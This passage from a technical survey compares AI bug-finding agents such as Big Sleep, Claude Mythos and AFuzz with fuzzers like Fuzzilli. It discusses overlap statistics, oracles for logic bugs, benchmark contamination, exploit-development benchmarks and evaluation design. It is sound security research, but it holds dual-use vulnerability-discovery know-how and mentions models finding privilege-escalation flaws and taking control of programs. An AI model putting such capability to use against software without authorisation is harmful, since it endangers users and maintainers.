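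Groß calls the final result of 45 to 37 roughly a tie. Chance could explain the gap, since if the two tools were equally likely to find each of the 82 vulnerabilities, one would lead by eight or more over 40% of the time. The filter can also shift a few bugs between the tools. When both report the same bug, whether each gets credit depends on which report the engineer mentions in the fix and which one somebody marks as the duplicate.

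Big Sleep matched Fuzzilli, a target-specific fuzzer with years of development behind it, on the kind of program Fuzzilli was built for. That is nevertheless a considerable change from 2024, when Project Zero expected a target-specific fuzzer to do at least as well as its agent on SQLite.

### How many bugs both tools found

Groß estimates the overlap between the vulnerabilities that the two tools found at 25% based on the bugs they reported, and at roughly 60% based on separate experiments. Since the tools tied, complete overlap would have meant that the agent repeats the fuzzer's work.

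The number of shared bugs depends on what the 25% is a percentage of, which the post's summary doesn't specify. The table applies each interpretation to the final counts of 37 and 45.

| 25% of what | Shared | Fuzzilli only | Big Sleep only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities | 9 | 28 | 36 |
| Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities | 11 | 26 | 34 |
| All vulnerabilities that either tool found | 16 | 21 | 29 |

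The last row uses the usual meaning of overlap between two lists, which is the number of shared bugs divided by the number of distinct bugs. Adding 37 and 45 counts every shared bug twice, so the number of shared bugs, s, comes from solving s / (82 − s) = 0.25. However, the filter removes duplicates, so a bug that both tools reported may appear in only one tool's count. If this always happens, the 82 vulnerabilities are all different and about 20 of them are shared.

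The number of shared bugs is therefore between 9 and 20. Even at 20, most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one tool.

Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap, because the bug tracker records only what each tool reported, which is less than what it could have found. If Fuzzilli finds a bug and an engineer fixes it before Big Sleep next reviews the code, Fuzzilli appears to be the only tool that could find it. The same happens in reverse when Big Sleep is first. Fixes can be quick, as with the ClusterFuzz report that closed within a day. Two reports of one bug may also look like different bugs if the crashes differ slightly.

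Chance lowers the figure further. Suppose the new code contained 100 bugs that either tool could find, and each tool independently had a 40% chance of finding any particular bug in the time available. On average, each tool would report 40 bugs, and 16 of these would be the same. Together they would find 64 different bugs, so the overlap would be 25%, which is very close to Groß's result even though the tools have identical abilities. Real tools would overlap more because some bugs are easier for both, but a low overlap is still weak evidence that the tools have different abilities.

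The second estimate tries to remove these effects. Google ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see how many both Fuzzilli and Big Sleep could in theory find, and the overlap rose to roughly 60%. If that is a share of all the vulnerabilities that either tool found, the 2026 counts would split into about 31 shared bugs, six for Fuzzilli alone and 14 for Big Sleep alone. This split is only an illustration, since the experiments covered a longer period and a different set of bugs.

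The second estimate could also be too high, because vulnerabilities from 2023 onward mostly have public fixes, and a model that has seen a fix in training may recognise the bug. The agent would then seem able to find more of the fuzzer's bugs than it could have found when they were new. This problem affects the 2026 production figures much less, because Big Sleep was reviewing newly written code.

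The 25% estimate is more useful for deciding whether to run both tools, because it describes what happens when both are running. Each catches many bugs that the other does not report in time. The 60% estimate is more relevant to whether the agent has an ability that the fuzzer lacks, and by that estimate a majority of the vulnerabilities were within reach of both.

### Bugs that only one tool found

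Under the 25% estimate, Fuzzilli did not report 29 to 36 of Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities. The illustration based on 60% reduces this to 14. Between about a third and four fifths of the agent's findings on this code therefore added to Fuzzilli's, and the lower end is more relevant to whether the agent has a new capability.

Fuzzilli also found vulnerabilities that Big Sleep missed, between 21 and 28 assuming the lower overlap and about six assuming the higher one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a plain fuzzer found only two planted bugs that every contestant missed, but the contestants were running their own fuzzers. On V8, where the agent's task was reviewing changes and writing tests, a separate fuzzer still contributed a lot. Groß concludes that the methods are complementary and recommends that software companies use both.

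The configuration problems that Groß filtered out are the clearest example of a type of bug that the agent can find and the fuzzer cannot. V8 doesn't crash when it accepts a setting it should have blocked, so Fuzzilli doesn't report the problem. Big Sleep could read the code that was supposed to block unsafe settings and see that it did not. The final comparison leaves these problems out because it counts only vulnerabilities. A comparison of all the bugs that developers later fixed would probably favor the agent more.

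Differences among the vulnerabilities themselves are harder to attribute to reading. As in the AI Cyber Challenge, some of the agent's advantage may come from knowing which code had changed, since Fuzzilli does not read the changes. But Fuzzilli can try an enormous number of combinations of JavaScript features, including some that a reader of the change would not think to try.

Other fuzzers might find vulnerabilities that Fuzzilli missed. *BCFuzz* describes a fuzzer that targets instructions JavaScript engines rarely execute. In 72 hours of testing on four mainstream engines, it found 1.67 times as many bugs as Fuzzilli. It found 21 previously unknown bugs in all, and developers had fixed 17 of them. These tests did not use the same V8 changes as Groß, so they do not show how many of Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities BCFuzz would have found. Google would have to run several fuzzers of different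 designs on the same changes to count the vulnerabilities that all of them miss.

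## Bugs that do not crash the program

In Groß's comparison, Big Sleep reported the configuration problems and Fuzzilli could not. These were logic bugs, which broke a rule without crashing the program. How much agents add on such bugs depends on how easily a person could give a fuzzer the missing rule and how often a model gets the rule wrong.

### Why running the faulty code is not enough

An older version of *regex*, a Rust library for searching text, had a typical logic bug. For some patterns, it returned a short match late in the text when a longer match started earlier. The bug caused no memory error, and the wrong answer looked like any other match. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) responds to a developer whose generic fuzzer had missed this bug because it had no oracle to recognize wrong answers. matklad wrote a small fuzzer that compared the library's answers with known right ones.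 It found a different bug in the same version and then this one, though matklad admits that knowing which bug to look for makes this weak evidence.

The lack of an oracle also hurts the search. A run that returns the wrong match may cover the same code as one that returns the right match, in which case a coverage-guided fuzzer would not keep the input and build on it.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains why nobody can supply one oracle for all such bugs. Every program should stay within its own memory, so the developers of AddressSanitizer could write one check that works for any C program. But other rules, such as "every voter can only vote once", belong to a single program, and somebody has to work out each of them separately.

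### Differential testing and other hand-built oracles

Differential testing lets testers check programs without writing down the right answers. They give the same input to two or more programs that do the same job and compare the outputs. *Differential Testing* (nchika, 2026) says the name spread from a 1998 paper by McKeeman, and applies the method to GNU coreutils and uutils, two implementations of basic Unix commands such as *ls* and *sort*.

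The method needs a second implementation, and it misses any mistake that both implementations make. A difference between the two is also not always a bug. They may format the same answer differently, or the specification may allow both answers. For example, C compilers handle undefined operations in different ways. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, describe YARPGen, a random program generator that avoids such operations and has found many compiler bugs.

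When no second implementation exists, building an oracle can be a research project. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs written for a system called eBPF, and a component called the verifier must first decide whether each one is safe. A fuzzer can easily generate eBPF programs, but it has no direct way to tell that the verifier made the wrong decision. Sun and Su (2024) solved part of the problem in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* by giving the test programs extra checks that a correct verifier should be able to validate. In *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues argue that earlier oracles detected bugs only through indirect signs, such as a later memory error, and therefore caught a narrow range of them. Their fuzzer uses an oracle based on a specification. Drescher (2026) describes building oracles for the barrier that browsers put between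 websites in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*.

A fuzzer can therefore find logic bugs once an expert has built the oracle. An agent adds something if it can work out on its own the rule that the oracle should check.

### Guessing a program's rules

Daikon, a tool that predates language models, guesses rules by watching a program run and listing the conditions that held every time. *SemLoc* (2026) compares these conditions with rules stated by language models for locating a known fault. Daikon proposed an average of 78 conditions per program, and the models proposed 3.4 rules. The researchers then ranked lines of code by the rules that failed near them. The faulty line came first in 32.2% of programs with the models' rules and in 3.8% with Daikon's conditions. Adding Daikon's conditions to the models' rules made the ranking worse.

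This is because Daikon learns only what the program did in passing tests, while a model can state what the program is supposed to do. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they also saw the failing tests. The task was also easier than finding a new bug, because a fault was already known to exist.

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes the kinds of rules that a model writes for this purpose. Some are simple, such as requiring a field to stay within its documented range. Others express what the code is meant to do. For example, if a function processes part of its input, the bytes consumed plus the bytes remaining must equal the input's size. A fuzzer can use such a rule as an oracle because a program that breaks it is wrong, even though the rule doesn't give the correct output.

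Rules that involve several parts of a program are harder to check. *Agora* (2026) deals with the protocols that let a group of computers agree on a shared record. It argues that most earlier detectors based on language models look for faulty patterns in one place and cannot reason about behaviour that depends on several components or on what happened at an earlier stage.

### Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs

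In December 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether a model can infer the rules it needs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the design. The company collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression program zstd and one in the compression format Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix but not the fix.

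The company tried four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses where it might break a rule, and tests the guess. In an informal correctness proof, the model argues step by step that the code obeys a rule, and a step that fails indicates a possible bug. The other two methods pair the model with a fuzzer and a symbolic execution engine.

In the blind trials the model had only the source code. In the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the program broke. Each method got three runs per bug and needed only one to succeed.

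| Method | Source code only | Broken rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | 0 | 13 found by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The main obstacle for the methods based on reading was not knowing the rule. Code review missed ten bugs in the blind trials but only one when the model knew the rule.

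According to Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, the fuzzer found only one of the 21 bugs, even with checks written by the model. Either the checks were poor or the fuzzer rarely generated an input that broke the rule being checked. The second explanation is plausible because random mutation works badly on SQL and compressed files. A fuzzer that already produced valid SQL might have done much better with the same checks.

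Antipov lists 13 bugs as the result for symbolic execution on this benchmark, but the model found those bugs while reading the source code. The symbolic execution engine only confirmed two of them.

### How the grading works

A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired versions differed in what they returned or output. This is a differential test with the repaired program as the second implementation. It makes the grading objective, but it also means that every bug in the set has an oracle. Any correct program that did the same job would have exposed these bugs, given the right input.

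For much of the benchmark, a tester can compare a program's output with another program's, for example by decoding the same image with image-png and libpng, or by running the same query on SQLite and another database. For zstd and Brotli, the tester need only compress some data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, although this would miss an error in compression that decompression reverses. Anthropic chose bugs that general-purpose oracles do not detect, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have scored close to zero. A fuzzer with hand-built comparisons like these would have been a much stronger baseline, but all four methods relied on a model.

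The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and the researchers scored them after the run ended. They assumed that a successful input reflected a correct understanding of the rule. With up to 1,000 attempts, however, an input could succeed by chance, and the score does not penalize inputs that showed no difference. Regehr and Livinskii separate a checking tool's errors into false alarms and missed alarms, and missed alarms are harder to measure because the tester needs cases that are known to be wrong. The 21 bugs supply such cases, but testing on them does not show how many false alarms the same agent would raise on code without a known bug.

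Counting the best of three runs also raises the scores. If all 21 bugs were equally hard, a method that found 11 of them within three tries each would succeed in about 22% of single runs. Some bugs are surely easier than others, so the average single-run success rate is between 22% and 52%.

With only 21 bugs in the set, code review's three-bug lead over proofs in the blind trials could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the model knew the rule. The difference between 11 and zero is much too large to be chance. But 17 of the 21 bugs come from two projects, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of software.

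### Nine models and what they remembered

Anthropic repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs and their fixes are public, so newer models have also had more opportunity to see them in training.

To check for this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that the newer models remembered some of them. The rise from one to 15 therefore reflects both better reasoning and better memory. The check may also miss some memories, since a model that can't describe a bug without the code may still recognise it when it sees the code.

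Mythos 5 found nine more bugs by code review once it knew the rules, so it evidently had no usable memory of those nine. Memory could still explain the 11 it found blind, which are the bugs that matter for the claim that models infer rules.

Anthropic also tested its own models on its own benchmark, and chose how much effort to put into each method. A specialist in fuzzing SQLite would probably have set up a stronger fuzzer. Anthropic's main conclusion, that the simplest methods worked best, is at least not the one that would most favour an elaborate system of its own.

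### New logic bugs

Bugs that nobody had reported are a better test of whether the models find bugs or remember them. Besides the 21, the models found 316 bugs in the old versions of the tested projects. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, so they are very likely real, but the models could have remembered them. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers, who have not yet judged whether they are real.

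Anthropic also ran the methods on current software. The informal proofs revealed more than a hundred violations in the eBPF verifier, according to Antipov. One had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. The kernel's developers received all the reports and have been releasing fixes. Another flaw, in a macOS helper program, gave any local user full control, and new hardware memory protections would not have stopped it. Anthropic also found several dozen cases where the Rust compiler accepts code that breaks the language's type rules.

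The eBPF result is the most useful one here because two research groups had already built fuzzers and special oracles for the verifier. If those tools could detect the bug from 2020, researchers had years to find it with them. Rerunning both fuzzers on the same kernel version would show how many of the hundred violations they can detect.

An informal proof can deal with any rule the model can state. But its steps are not machine-checked, unlike those of Anthropic's no-crash proofs, so it is useful for finding bugs but cannot show that none remain.

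### Property tests written by an agent

A model can also write the rule and leave the search to an ordinary tool. In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should hold for every valid input, such as that a sorted list never decreases, and a library generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 do the programmer's part for 100 Python packages. The agent proposed properties after reading the documentation, function names and source code, wrote tests using the standard property-based testing library Hypothesis, and investigated every failure before reporting it.

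One of the bugs it found was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers, sometimes returned negative ones. A fuzzer would not have flagged this, because returning a negative number does not crash the program. The agent supplied the rule that the numbers must be positive, and ordinary testing with Hypothesis then found a case that broke it. The maintainers accepted a fix.

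The agent produced 984 reports on 933 modules. Maaz and colleagues randomly sampled 50 from the 80% that a model scored highest. They judged 56% of the sample valid, with a margin of error of about 14 points, and 32% both valid and worth a maintainer's time. The valid share of all 984 was probably lower, because the sample excluded the lowest-scored reports.

Two of the researchers scored each report separately and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the differences by discussion. Crashes leave much less room for such disagreement but do not eliminate it, because bad harnesses can cause false crashes.

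The model fees came to $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. These figures exclude the time people spent checking.

### Old bugs as starting points

An agent can also take a rule from a previously fixed bug. *Agentic Fuzzing* describes AFuzz, a system from the Korean university KAIST that uses past bug reports as seeds for variant analysis, the method Big Sleep used on SQLite. Agents work out the root cause of each bug, then write test programs for other places where it might recur. AFuzz also records the ideas it has tried at each place in the code so that it does not repeat work when reports are similar.

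In about a month on V8, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 of 3,146 old reports and found 37 distinct bugs. Four were vulnerabilities that earned rewards totalling $35,000. Using the same V8 reports as seeds, it found another 18 distinct bugs in two other JavaScript engines, SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore. A fuzzer could hardly have found these bugs from V8 reports, since it can mutate an old test program but cannot extract the mistake behind it.

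In the paper's main example, two of V8's compilers each stored a count in a field too small for it. Big Sleep had found the flaw in one compiler, and AFuzz found its counterpart in the other. The two pieces of code look different, and the inputs that expose the flaws are written in different languages.

However, V8's developers had already placed an assertion at the faulty line of the second compiler. The assertion is active only in test builds, but a fuzzer running such a build would have reported the bug if it had generated the right program. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can reach a fault than that it can recognise one. Some of the old reports also came from fuzzers, so AFuzz was partly building on their work.

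The design of the system seems to matter less than the model. In a test on 100 seeds, AFuzz's four-stage design found nine bugs, the most of any version, but a single agent that organised its own work did about as well. Anthropic also found that simple methods were enough. Cost limited the researchers more than design did, since their budget covered less than a quarter of the available seeds.

### The cost of false reports

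When an agent judges a program without an oracle, its reports depend on guesses about what the developers meant. Maaz and colleagues' agent assumed that python-dateutil's function for computing the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. In some years it does not when asked for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. The agent also expected a class in the *requests* library to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and parent class, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

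More computing would not settle either case. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude that only maintainers can decide what the correct property is when their code rests on an unstated assumption. They paid three experts to review the most important reports, which took an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any report that one of the three doubted. At that rate, reviewing all 984 reports would have taken about 25 working weeks, while the agents wrote them in 137 hours.

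Filtering raises the share of valid reports but discards real bugs. When the model scored every report against a stricter set of criteria, 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid. If 56% of the top four fifths of reports were valid, that group contained about 440 valid reports, and the strict filter kept roughly 4% of them.

The agent can also check its own claims before anyone reads them. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* describes how the database company tells its model to trace the whole chain of execution or to write and run a small test. A test that runs proves that the program behaves as the bug report describes, but not that the behaviour is wrong, which a sanitizer establishes for memory errors.

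Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* starts instead from a rule the company wrote for its own blockchain software, so no one has to guess what the developers intended. The rule is that every accepted transaction must be able to pay its fees. The company wrote a machine-checked proof in Rocq that a model of its system obeys this rule. The proof took four person-weeks in 2025, and the company thinks agents could now do most of the work.

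Even valid reports take up maintainers' time. Keles filed more than 500 reports from property-based testing in a month and sorted as many as possible by hand, but still wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important enough to report (*Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, 2026). eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* says some maintainers have asked Anthropic to disclose bugs more slowly. It counts 530 reported bugs that Anthropic had rated as high or critical security flaws, and 75 patched. Logic bugs without a security effect are likely to wait longer, and a maintainer has to decide whether each one is a bug at all.

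## How capability evaluations can separate reasoning from search

AI companies usually use standard tests to measure how well a new model finds bugs, and they publish the scores when they release it. A score reflects the whole setup, including the model's tools, its budget and any hints it received. To learn whether the model succeeded by reading code or by trying many inputs, researchers have to compare that setup with one without the model or without the fuzzer. The standard tests rarely include this comparison.

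### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these tests, has 1,507 tasks, each based on a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz found in one of 188 C and C++ projects. The agent receives the source code from just before the fix, along with a description of the bug's rough location, type and cause, typically about 24 words long. It must write an input that triggers the bug, and it can try again after seeing how the program reacts. An input succeeds if a sanitizer stops the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

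Level 1, the standard task, gives the agent a description of the bug. Level 0 leaves out the description, so the agent has to discover the bug. Level 2 adds a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the fix.

Scores have risen quickly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best result on the full set was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. In its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and says that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. It thinks some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as a description that does not match the fix, so it reads little into the difference between 90% and 95%.

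### What a high CyberGym score shows

Every CyberGym task has a known solution because a fuzzer found one. The benchmark therefore excludes bugs that OSS-Fuzz could not reach or that no sanitizer detects. A model that solved all 1,507 tasks would have matched the fuzzers on bugs they had already found, working from a description of each one.

The fuzzers had far more time than the agents but no descriptions. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. That is a poor baseline for the agents, because OSS-Fuzz searches a whole project for any bug, while the agent looks for one bug near a known place. A directed fuzzer aimed at the place in the description would be a fairer comparison. In the tests of Locus, even undirected AFL++ triggered all 28 known bugs within a day, although those bugs may have been easier than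 CyberGym's. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues compared eleven models and four agent systems but no fuzzer.

The score is still some evidence of reasoning. Most of the 2025 runs stopped after 100 steps, and a fuzzer that could try only 100 inputs would solve almost nothing. In one run that Wang and colleagues report, the bug description named the faulty function and the triggering condition. The agent read the function, found a sample file of the right format in the project, and altered it to meet the condition. That file failed, but a slightly longer one worked. The agent mostly read code and made one guess at the end, but the description had already included the hardest part to work out.

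An agent using GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0, where it had fewer hints. The Level 0 figure understates what the agent found, because inputs that trigger a bug other than the target don't count.

Some of those other bugs were new, and these are better evidence of reach than the score. The agents' inputs crashed supposedly repaired programs 759 times. When Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions, 35 still caused crashes, revealing nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. They then ran two models without descriptions on 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports. GPT-4.1 found seven new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with four found by both. OSS-Fuzz had not reported any of these bugs, but without a fresh fuzzer run on the same versions, we can't tell how many it would soon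 have found.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. An agent has to find the bug, prove it with an input and write a patch that keeps the program's own tests passing. Agents patched bugs well but struggled to find and trigger them. The vulnerabilities still come from OSS-Fuzz, so a high score would again be little evidence that an agent can find bugs that fuzzing misses. The agent also works in the project's build environment, where it could in principle build and run its own fuzzer, and evaluators would need its logs to tell whether it had.

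### Bugs a model may remember

OSS-Fuzz publishes its bugs once maintainers have fixed them, so a model may have seen a bug, its fix and the triggering input in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's success on bugs disclosed before and after its training cutoff:

| Model | Solved, older bugs | Solved, newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
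| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect, but the test could have detected only a large one. GPT-4.1 solved eight of the 142 newer bugs, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 11%. Memorization could therefore explain none of its success on the older bugs, or more than half. The other three models did slightly better on the newer bugs, which makes a large general effect unlikely for models of that time.

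Researchers cannot repeat this test on the latest models. The newest bug in CyberGym dates from April 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a training cutoff of June 2026, so every bug in the set predates that model's cutoff. Newer models also solve far more of the tasks, and they may recall more from training as well as reason better.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in a footnote how Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when Anthropic's team asked it to exploit known Linux flaws. That is one reason the team turned to unknown vulnerabilities, which a model cannot have memorised.

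Unknown vulnerabilities have a different weakness as a test. Nobody knows how many there are to find, so a model that finds 20 may have found most of them or a tiny share. Planted bugs, as used in the AI Cyber Challenge, avoid both this problem and memorisation, but they take a lot of work to write and may be easier to recognise than accidental ones. Another option is to keep adding recent bugs. Shi and colleagues automated most of the work of turning OSS-Fuzz reports into tasks, so they could replace old tasks as models' training cutoffs advance. This would prevent models from relying on memory, but the new tasks would still be bugs that a fuzzer had found.

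### Tests run by AI companies and governments

In Anthropic's own test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source repositories. They graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first level 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times, and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

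This test is better evidence of reach than CyberGym, because fuzzers had already been running on these projects. If Anthropic used current versions of all of them, OSS-Fuzz had missed most of the 595 crashes. But one bug in shared code can crash several entry points, so the 595 crashes may come from far fewer bugs. Some may also have been on OSS-Fuzz's list of unfixed bugs, as one of the issues from the AI Cyber Challenge was. Crashes with a known cause would be easy to remove.

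Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview only with earlier models. With little else changed, the better model roughly doubled the number of crashes on this test. It might have done so by reading code more carefully or by setting up its own searches better, and the crash counts do not show which.

A fuzzer baseline would have cost only about $9,000 at the cloud rates in the Gondar study, based on one processor core running for a day on each of the 7,000 entry points, or 168,000 core-hours. Anthropic could reply that OSS-Fuzz has already run that baseline for years, which is mostly right for code that has not changed recently and whose harnesses still work. A one-day run would show where those conditions fail.

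The upper levels of the test measure a different skill. A fuzzer reports a crash and stops there, whereas taking control of a program means working out what an attacker could do with the fault. Several newer tests measure only this skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe two of them:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, along with each fix, and a budget of 300 turns. It checks 16 separate abilities by running the result, and repeats each attempt three times.
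- ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack.

These tests start with a known bug, so there is nothing for a fuzzer to find. The natural baseline would be an older automatic exploit generator, like those the Cyber Grand Challenge finalists built, but Cheng and colleagues compared only language models.

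Tests of bug finding could copy two features of exploit evaluations. One is counting only successes that use the intended flaw, which lowers Mythos Preview's total in ExploitGym from 226 to 157. The other is using incidents that the models could not have seen in training. An evaluation on smart contracts does this with 12 real thefts, all reported after the training cutoff of every model tested.

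Company reports have moved away from CyberGym. Anthropic still included it in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, but the card for Mythos 5.1 covers ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and a test on the Firefox browser. The card's summary compares Mythos 5.1 with two earlier Claude models. Endor Labs, a security company, wrote that the tests Anthropic highlighted when it launched Claude Fable 5 mostly measure reproducing vulnerabilities and attacking. Government tests are even further from fuzzing. The UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on security puzzles and simulated networks, where a fuzzer is not an obvious competitor.

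Model developers mostly publish comparisons between models. These help customers choose a model and companies track their progress, but they cannot show how much of a result an older tool would have produced.

### Rules for comparing fuzzers

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found problems in every evaluation. To compare fuzzers fairly, they recommend running each one many times for at least 24 hours per run, reporting its starting seeds, and using a statistical test to check whether a difference in results could be due to chance.

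When each tool runs only a few times, one can beat the other by chance. If two equally good tools each run three times on a program, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between them. In two of these, every run of one tool beats every run of the other, so this happens by chance 10% of the time. With five runs each, it happens less than 1% of the time. Many evaluations of agents use three runs or fewer, although testing on many separate bugs can partly make up for this.

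Klees and colleagues also recommend counting known bugs instead of crashes. In one experiment, AFL treated 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct, but nine fixes dealt with all of them.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, examined 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many lacked statistical tests. They also warn against using CVE identifiers as a measure of success, because researchers had requested and received them for bugs of doubtful importance. They argue that researchers should compare a new fuzzer with the one it was built on. By the same rule, developers of an agent that contains AFL++ would also have to test AFL++ alone.

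Lin and colleagues describe an evaluation by seven things: the software and task, the context available, the model, the tools, the checks on the answer, the budget, and human help. They consider two scores directly comparable only if the researchers have controlled or analysed every difference in these. In this scheme, a fuzzer running alone is a setup with no model, and an agent without a fuzzer is one with fewer tools. If the agent also gets a description of the bug that the fuzzer cannot use, both the model and the context differ, and the result no longer shows what the model contributed.

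Based on the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter their own baseline systems alongside the contestants, so that everyone has a reference point from the same conditions. They also recommend that organisers design the logs for later study, recording intermediate results and the reasons for each decision. When a system runs fuzzers, a solver and several agents together, such logs are the only way to determine which part found a bug.

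### Six features of a test that separates the two

Together, these rules and the problems with existing tests suggest what an evaluation should include.

Researchers can run the evaluation without the model to measure what older tools already do, and without the fuzzer to measure what the model can do by reading code and running a few experiments. They also need a run that combines the two, since finding some bugs takes both.

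A comparison between a fuzzer and an agent should use matched budgets. Money is the easiest common measure, because a fuzzer uses processor time and an agent mostly uses paid model calls. Which side has the larger budget can depend on whether it is measured in time or money. In the ConcoLLMic experiment, the older tools ran about twelve times as long as ConcoLLMic, but at the Gondar rates their time costs about $5, compared with $54 for the model. Running both sides at several budgets would show whether the gap in results closes.

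Labelling each task by whether a fuzzer solves it helps show whether an agent adds anything beyond fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues labelled the contest bugs this way. Claude Code succeeded on 26 of the 40 C bugs, but all 26 could be among the 30 that the plain fuzzer triggered.

A label records only that a certain fuzzer failed with a certain budget, but the bug itself sometimes shows why. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that became harmful in 2010. It occurs only when a single frame has more than 65,000 parts, because the number identifying a part then collides with a reserved value. Ordinary video frames have a handful of parts. Each added part runs the same code, so coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer toward that many. This mechanism is better evidence that the bug is hard to fuzz than another failed run would be.

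Evaluations can use only bugs newer than the model's training data, either planted bugs or bugs in newly written code. Where this is impossible, researchers can report results for old and new bugs separately, as Wang and colleagues did, and include enough new bugs to detect a moderate difference.

Researchers should state whether the agent was told the type of bug, its location or the change that introduced it, and give the fuzzer the same information in a form it can use. A directed fuzzer can use a location, and a fuzzer can watch for one type of bug with the right sanitizer enabled. Fuzzers can't use some hints, such as a description of what the programmer intended, and the agent's ability to use them is part of what it adds. Running the agent without such a hint would show how much it matters.

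Evaluations should count distinct bugs rather than crashes or reports, because a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashes from one fault and an agent can describe one fault in several reports. depthfirst also recommends that evaluations report the number of false alarms for each confirmed bug, which matters most for bugs that no sanitizer can confirm.

The table compares the main bug-finding studies on these features. "No" means that the researchers did not include the feature or did not report it.

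| Study | Fuzzer alone | Model without a fuzzer | Matched budgets | Fuzzer's bugs labelled | Bugs newer than training data | Same hints | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gondar, Java | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 32 of 54 | Partly | Yes |
| ConcoLLMic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The 11 new bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Locus | Yes | No | Running time only | Yes | 7 of 35 | Partly | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain V2 | No | No | No | Later, by others | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
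| AI Cyber Challenge | Afterwards | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Big Sleep on SQLite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on V8 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 21 logic bugs | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CyberGym | No | Partly | No | All are fuzzer finds | For some 2025 models | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz | No | No | No | No | Probably | Yes | No |

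The table leaves out the studies of model-written harnesses because an ordinary fuzzer does all the searching in them.

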